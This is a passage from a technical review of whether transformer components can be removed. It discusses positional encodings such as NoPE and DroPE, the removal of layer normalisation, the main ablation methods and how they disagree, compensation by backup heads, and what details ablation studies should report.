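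Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, explain how the NoPE layers can still respond to distance. Suppose a sliding-window layer averages the last $w$ tokens, and the token vectors are unrelated to one another. Two outputs that are $d$ places apart share $w-d$ of their terms, so their cosine similarity is about

$$1-\frac dw \quad\text{for } d<w,$$

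and zero beyond that. A later NoPE layer, which compares vectors by content, can use this similarity to favour nearby tokens. A causal NoPE layer that averages all tokens up to place $i$ gives a similarity of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{i-d+1}{i+1}} .$$

When each average covers a sliding window of 128 tokens, the averages at two positions 64 tokens apart have a cosine similarity of 0.5. When each average covers all the preceding text, the similarity is 0.97 at position 1,000 and rises toward 1 as the text grows. The running averages that let a small causal NoPE model recover order therefore give only a weak signal in long texts, while the signal from a sliding window stays the same. In models of up to 350 million parameters, Dawes and colleagues found that the preference for nearby tokens was present before training and grew stronger during it.

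Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, varied the proportions of rotary and NoPE heads in models of 376 and 776 million parameters. Three rotary heads to every NoPE head usually worked best, both within and beyond the training length, and a larger share of NoPE heads worsened performance on longer texts. Their mixed models also reached a lower training loss than purely rotary ones. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) reports that rotating as few as 10% of the dimensions in each head can match full rotary encoding, whereas rotating none slows training and can cause sudden jumps in the loss.

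The training method also affects how well a model handles long texts. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) took SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model with both rotary and NoPE layers, and limited the rotary layers to a window of 4,000 tokens. They trained it further on texts of that length with dropout, which sets random entries of the internal vectors to zero. The model then retrieved a hidden item perfectly from texts 64 times as long. In separate runs, longer training made performance on long texts worse, and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, sped up the decline. Gelberg and colleagues use weight decay in all their runs, so their training method may partly explain why their rotary models do poorly on long texts.

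### Why abrupt deletion might work in these models

DroPE removes the positional encoding abruptly from a pretrained language model, much as Yang and colleagues removed the bias from their fully trained recall networks. DroPE's main comparison also retrains for about as many steps, but its model recovers, unlike the recall networks. Several differences between the two setups could explain this, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

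The two experiments differ most obviously in the amount of retraining. Gelberg and colleagues retrained for 2,000 steps on a total of about 2.1 billion tokens. The recall network's retraining took 2,550 steps of 64 prompts each and used about 5 million tokens in total, about 400 times fewer.

Depth may also help, because a 24-layer model has many ways to rebuild positional information from the causal mask before later layers use it, while the recall network had only two layers.

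A model may also recover more easily on ordinary text than on a recall task. Many next-token predictions need only a rough idea of word order, so each small repair lowers the loss and further training can build on it. In pure recall, partly repairing a circuit may barely improve the score.

Another possibility is that a language model may already get positional information from its causal mask as well as its rotary encoding, so retraining has less to rebuild. Image classifiers give some indirect evidence, because they have no causal mask. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports that setting one classifier's position vectors to zero, without retraining, cut its accuracy from 84.6% to 23.5%. Another classifier had both position vectors and rotations. With the rotations switched off, a probe could still read each patch's position from a middle layer (88.6% correct, compared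 with 85.1% before), but classification accuracy fell from 80.5% to 37.4%. A second source of position is therefore enough only if the remaining weights can use it, and retraining could adjust them to do so.

The learning rate is the only factor whose effect was measured directly. Gelberg and colleagues retrained the smaller SmolLM at peak rates of 0.00003 and 0.0003 and got final losses of 2.71 and 2.53, respectively. At 0.001, training became unstable and the loss ended at 6.33, but normalising the queries and keys at the same rate brought it down to 2.50. Recovery therefore depends on steps large enough to move the weights away from their old solution, although larger steps might also have helped a model that kept its positional encoding.

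Giving the recall network 400 times as much retraining after abruptly deleting its positional embeddings would help explain its failure. If it recovers, the failure was mainly due to too little retraining. If its accuracy stays low, depth or the task itself becomes the more likely explanation.

### Layer normalisation

Researchers have also removed layer normalisation, a standard component that keeps the size of the internal vectors under control. For a token vector $h$ whose entries have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it computes

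$$\gamma\odot\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+b,$$

where $\gamma$ and $b$ are learned and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Because $\sigma$ differs from token to token, the operation is not linear. Replacing $\sigma$ with a constant average makes it linear apart from the added $b$, and it can then merge into the neighbouring weights.

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) describes removing the normalisation layers from the smallest version of GPT-2 one at a time, with some training after each removal. The loss sometimes jumped to about 20, worse than the 10.8 that comes from guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Further training brought it back to roughly its original value.

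*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) extends the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, again removing the normalisation layers in sequence. Unlike the SmolLM experiments, it includes control models that keep their normalisation and train for the same number of steps. The models without normalisation ended with a slightly higher loss than these controls, and longer training did not close the gap, so normalisation makes a small lasting contribution even though the models work without it.

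Removing all of GPT-2's normalisation layers at once makes the model unstable, according to *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026). That paper instead uses a shared gate that falls to zero along a cosine curve, much like fade-to-zero training. The fade removed every normalisation layer except the last, and losses were in the same range as with one-at-a-time removal. In this respect, layer normalisation is more like the positional bias in the small recall networks than like rotary encoding, which Gelberg and colleagues deleted from all layers in a single step. The removal experiments in these three papers show that a trained model can lose normalisation, but not that training needed it, because none of them trains GPT-2 from scratch without it.

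## What ablation can and cannot show about removability

Researchers use "ablation" for different kinds of experiment. Yang and colleagues set a gate to zero in a trained network, which tests what that particular set of weights depends on. Arora and colleagues train new Mamba networks without the short convolution, which tests what gradient descent can find without it.

### What each procedure asks

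| Procedure | Question |
|---|---|
| Set the component's output to zero | Does this trained network work if the component contributes nothing? |
| Replace the output with its average over many prompts | Does the network need the part of the output that varies between prompts? |
| Replace the output with the output from another prompt | Does the network need an output that fits the current prompt? |
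| Remove the component and retrain | Can this network learn to do without it in a given number of steps? |
| Train without the component from the start | Can a network of this design learn the task in a given number of steps without ever having it? |

The third procedure is usually called resample ablation. These tests can disagree. Suppose a network adds one number from an attention head to another from the rest of the network, and answers "yes" when the sum is positive.

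| Right answer | Head | Rest of the network | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 11 | −8 | 3 |
| No | 9 | −12 | −3 |

Setting the head's output to zero makes the sums −8 and −12, so the network always answers "no" and is right half the time. Replacing the output with its average, 10, makes the sums 2 and −2, and every answer is right. Swapping the head's outputs between the two prompts makes the sums 1 and −1, and the answers are still right.

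Zero ablation makes the head look essential because it removes a constant 10 that the rest of the network has learned to cancel. Mean ablation keeps that constant and removes a small signal of ±1, which only reinforces what the rest already computes, so the head looks almost redundant. The failure under zero ablation is real, but retraining could easily repair it by adding 10 to the rest of the network's contribution.

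Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, favour mean ablation and resampling because these keep a network closer to its normal activity. But the mean can be a value the component never produces. For example, a head that outputs 5 on half the prompts and −5 on the others averages 0. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges this kind of objection but still uses mean ablation. In its early experiments, patching in activity from other prompts made good scores easier to get, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

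Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They take two prompts with opposite answers, on which the component outputs $a$ and $a'$. Replacing $a$ with a value $v$ then has the dose

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a},\qquad m=\frac{a+a'}{2}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 swaps in the other prompt's value. In the example above, zero ablation on the "yes" prompt is a dose of −10, ten times as far from the midpoint as the swap. On the "no" prompt it is a dose of +10, which pushes the network further towards the right answer. The strength of zero ablation therefore depends on the data.

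*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead replaces a component's output with the constant that raises the loss least. It proves that this constant never raises the loss more than zero, mean or resample ablation does. In effect, the method retrains one vector and leaves every other weight unchanged. It is useful for questions of removability because engineers who delete a component can build a constant into the network in its place.

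### A positional bias needs a different test

Mean and resample ablation can completely miss a network's dependence on a positional bias. The bias $b_{t-i}$ depends only on the distance between two tokens, so for any given pair of positions it is the same in every prompt. Replacing it with its average over prompts, or with its value from another prompt, changes nothing. Replacing it with the best possible constants would show no damage either, because the existing entries are already constants.

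Averaging over distances has the opposite effect. Every visible token then gets the same bonus $\bar b$, which cancels in the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{s_{t,i}+\bar b}}{\sum_j e^{s_{t,j}+\bar b}}=\frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{t,j}}}.$$

Depending on what the experimenter averages over, mean ablation of a positional bias can leave the bias intact or remove it completely, which is the same as setting it to zero.

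Miller and colleagues describe a similar case in a small network compiled from a program that outputs, at each token, the share of characters so far that are "x". One of the network's connections supplies only positional information. That connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resample ablation, which preserves it. Three automatic methods based on resampling had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues also used resampling to define the true circuit.

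Setting a gate to zero is therefore a suitable way to test Yang and colleagues' bias. Their batch averages suit attention heads, whose outputs vary with the prompt, but scores from the two methods are not directly comparable.

### How much the choice matters in practice

Much of the evidence on ablation methods comes from indirect object identification, a task in which a language model picks one of two names. Given "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave the book to", the model should continue with "Ann". Earlier researchers had traced this behaviour in GPT-2 to a circuit of attention heads. When everything outside the circuit was replaced with average activations, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name.

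Miller and colleagues found that this score depended heavily on the method. Using activity from other prompts instead of averages lowered it, and cutting individual connections instead of whole heads raised it. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means that the right name has a larger margin in the reduced network than in the full one, so some of the deleted parts must have been reducing that margin.

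Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found much closer agreement. When they removed the most important attention heads and feed-forward blocks for six tasks in five language models, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports complete agreement in a narrower case, where a model learns from its prompt to add one to every sum. Disabling certain heads returned the model to ordinary addition every time, whether the ablation used zeros, averages or values specific to each prompt.

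How much of the model was removed may explain part of this difference. Miller and colleagues kept a circuit and replaced everything else, while Li and Subramani removed only the circuit. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) also found that when only selected heads were kept, scores varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In one Llama model, keeping only one selection of heads preserved accuracy well, yet deleting it did much less damage than deleting another selection, so a set of heads can be sufficient for a task without being necessary.

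Removing a component may also cause a large drop in accuracy even if the component is not specific to the task. Li and Subramani compare removing each task's circuit with removing a random set of components of the same size and type. Removing a task's own circuit usually lowered accuracy more than removing the random set, but removing another task's circuit often lowered it almost as much as removing the task's own. With one of their two methods for finding circuits, the difference between own and other circuits averaged only 0.7 percentage points. Ablation experiments therefore need a control component and a control task. Yang and colleagues' content gate, which hardly mattered for recall, serves as a control component.

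### Two questions and four outcomes

The following table combines the two questions about a component, using Yang and colleagues' experiments with the positional bias.

| | Training without the bias succeeded | Training without the bias failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network survives removal | Faded regression | Faded recall |
| Trained network does much worse after removal | Unforced regression | Unforced recall |

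An ablation score measures how much a trained network depends on the bias. Finding out whether a task can be learned without the bias requires training other networks from random weights, with the bias absent throughout. Switching off the bias badly hurts both unforced networks, but the regression task, unlike the other, was also learned without it. Failure after ablation therefore does not prove that a task cannot be learned without the bias.

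The reverse inference fails too, because the faded recall networks work without the bias although training without it failed.

Both answers also depend on the amount of training. The entries in the right-hand column are failures after 3,600 steps, and longer training might move both recall entries to the left. Retraining can change an entry's row, as it does for language models after DroPE removes their rotary encoding.

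Some ablations lower accuracy without reducing it to chance, so their results do not fit a yes-or-no table. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a one-layer network with two heads on a symbolic version of the name task. Each prompt contains three names, two of them the same, and the answer is the name that occurs once. The network was always right with positional embeddings and about 70% accurate without them, compared with 50% for choosing at random between the two names in the prompt. Adhikari concludes that positional embeddings are not strictly necessary, but in this experiment the network achieved a perfect score only with them.

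The missing 30% may come from how the network scores names, though this explanation is not taken from the paper. It cannot come from missing information, because the order of the names does not affect the answer. Without positional embeddings, if the heads treat all names alike, a name's final score is a linear function of how often it occurs. The right name occurs once, the wrong one twice and the other names in the vocabulary not at all. A linear function cannot be higher at one than at both zero and two, so the network can do well only by treating some names differently from others. Positional embeddings avoid this problem by letting the heads treat the three places differently. A feed-forward layer might also solve it, in which case the result reflects the limits of this tiny network more than the nature of the task.

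### Why the same failure means different things

Removing the bias damaged the regression network that had been trained with it, but networks trained with the bias fixed at zero reached an error similar to the intact network's. The bias is therefore probably not necessary for learning regression.

In recall from separate tokens, the bias helps with a particular step, pairing each key with its value. Pairing is of little use until the network can match the query to a key, and matching is of little use until the pairs exist. A toy model, which is not from any of these papers, shows how this can delay learning. Let $p$ be the quality of the pairing and $m$ the quality of the matching, each between 0 and 1, and let performance be their product $pm$. Following the gradient gives

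$$\frac{dp}{dt}=m,\qquad \frac{dm}{dt}=p .$$

If $p$ and $m$ both start at 0.001, they grow exponentially and reach 1 after $\ln 1000\approx6.9$ units of time. If a bias makes $p=1$ from the start, $m$ reaches 1 in about one unit. A run that stops after three units would succeed with the bias and fail without it, although a long enough run would succeed either way.

The toy model shows only that a short run can fail because learning needs more time. Real training is much more complicated, and the toy model does not show that Yang and colleagues' small networks would eventually learn recall.

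Token format matters for the same reason. If a recall network trained on paired tokens failed after its bias was removed, it would more likely have lost a convenience than a necessary step, because the data already supply the pairing.

### Two cases from individual attention heads

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, analysed a two-layer induction network with one head per layer. Each prompt contains a token s twice, the second time at the end, and the network must output the token m that followed the first s. They split the weights into simple pieces and recovered the expected circuit. In the first layer, each token's key matches the positional encoding of the next position, so m attends to the s before it. When they removed the positional encoding from m's query, m's attention to s fell from 1.0 to 0.0941, although the key of s still had its positional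 information.

This is strong evidence that the trained head uses position. But 0.0941 is an attention weight, not an accuracy, and it is roughly what each token would get if m spread its attention evenly over eleven tokens. An even share is enough for the running-average mechanism described earlier, but Christensen and Smith's second layer was trained on a much stronger signal. The experiment shows what this network relies on, but it does not test whether another network could learn the task without positional encoding.

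Attention patterns can also be a poor guide to which heads matter. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention-only network on pairs of images, with a label after each pair giving the order of its images. At the end of the prompt, the network had to label a pair it had already seen, which it could do by matching the pair and copying its label. They measured each second-layer head's induction strength, defined as its attention from the query to the correct earlier token minus its average attention to the incorrect ones.

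They then removed these heads one at a time. Removing head 4 badly hurt performance, although its induction strength was low. Removing any other head had little effect. To test whether the induction heads still mattered, they removed every head except head 4 and one other, which they varied. (The figure caption gives the head they always kept as head 0.) Accuracy rose with the induction strength of the other head, so induction did matter.

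This pattern can arise if the heads' contributions simply add up. Suppose the right answer needs a margin of 2 and each of four induction heads adds 1.5. Removing one head leaves 4.5, which is still enough, but removing three leaves only 1.5. Geerts and colleagues suggest that head 4 has a separate role, routing essential information, that no other head can fill.

The heads' roles also depended on training history. When Geerts and colleagues first trained the same kind of network on in-context linear regression, they found no induction circuit, and attention was spread over many positions and heads. A list of essential heads from one network may therefore be wrong for another of the same design.

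### When other components compensate

Some attention heads seem to matter only after others are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) examine the three GPT-2 heads that do most to output the right name in indirect object identification. The model's margin for that name was originally 2.57, and removing all three heads lowered it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

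Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on an intact network cannot always distinguish a dormant backup head from an irrelevant one. They therefore measure the effect of removing each head both with the main heads present and with them removed. If the effect is larger without the main heads, the head is probably a backup. This comparison ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. The best tested method that uses only the intact network does so 67% of the time.

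Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that many of the compensating components were active all along, as counterweights that oppose a signal in the intact model and stop when it disappears. Suppose a head adds 5 to the right answer's score and a counterweight subtracts 2, for a total of 3. Without the head, the counterweight has nothing to oppose, so the total is 0. Removing the head therefore lowers the score by 3 instead of 5, even though no other component has taken over its function.

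To test this, they varied the dose given to the main neurons behind a model's true-or-false verdicts. If a component is a counterweight, its contribution should change in a straight line with the dose $\lambda$:

$$E(\lambda)=E(0)+\gamma\lambda,\qquad \gamma<0 .$$

A dormant backup should instead stay inactive until the signal has weakened enough to activate it. Of 81 units that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines also predicted responses at intermediate doses left out of the fit. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. These results are good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases, but the main experiments cover only one task and a single answer token.

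*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports two responses to removing ten retrieval heads one at a time from Pythia-410M, a small language model. Backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying nearly stopped doing so. In the models tested, these responses did not exactly compensate for the lost contribution.

Compensation by other components is a serious problem for anyone who uses ablation to find out what a component does. It matters less for removability, because a component is removable if the network works without it, whatever takes over. But even if the network works without each component separately, it may not work without all of them. Removing a positional encoding affects every head that uses it, including any that might otherwise have served as backups.

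### What to report

Miller and colleagues recommend describing ablation procedures precisely. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) separates the causal effect of a set of heads from whether the result holds in other settings. Claims about removability need the same care because six details can change their meaning.

| Detail | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
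| Task | The task, its error measure, and the scores for guessing and for the best possible answer | A doubled regression error and a fall to chance in recall are hard to compare |
| Token format | Whether inputs and outputs share a token, and whether there is a causal mask | Sharing a token removes the need for pairing |
| Intervention | What was removed, from which heads, and what replaced it | Averaging a positional bias over prompts leaves it intact |
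| Retraining budget | Steps, examples and learning rate after removal, even if there was no retraining | A network may fail at first and recover later |
| Seeds | The number of independent runs and the result of each | An average can hide a mixture of success and failure |
| From-scratch control | The same design trained without the component, with its depth and training length | Ablation alone cannot show whether the task can be learned without it |

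The number of runs matters most when the control fails. If training succeeds with probability $r$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all fail is $(1-r)^n$. Five failures out of five are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/5}\approx0.45 .$$

Yang and colleagues' five forced-zero runs show that training without the bias is unreliable at 3,600 steps. Five runs are too few to show that it never works, even at that length, because ruling out a success rate above 10% would take 29 failures in a row.
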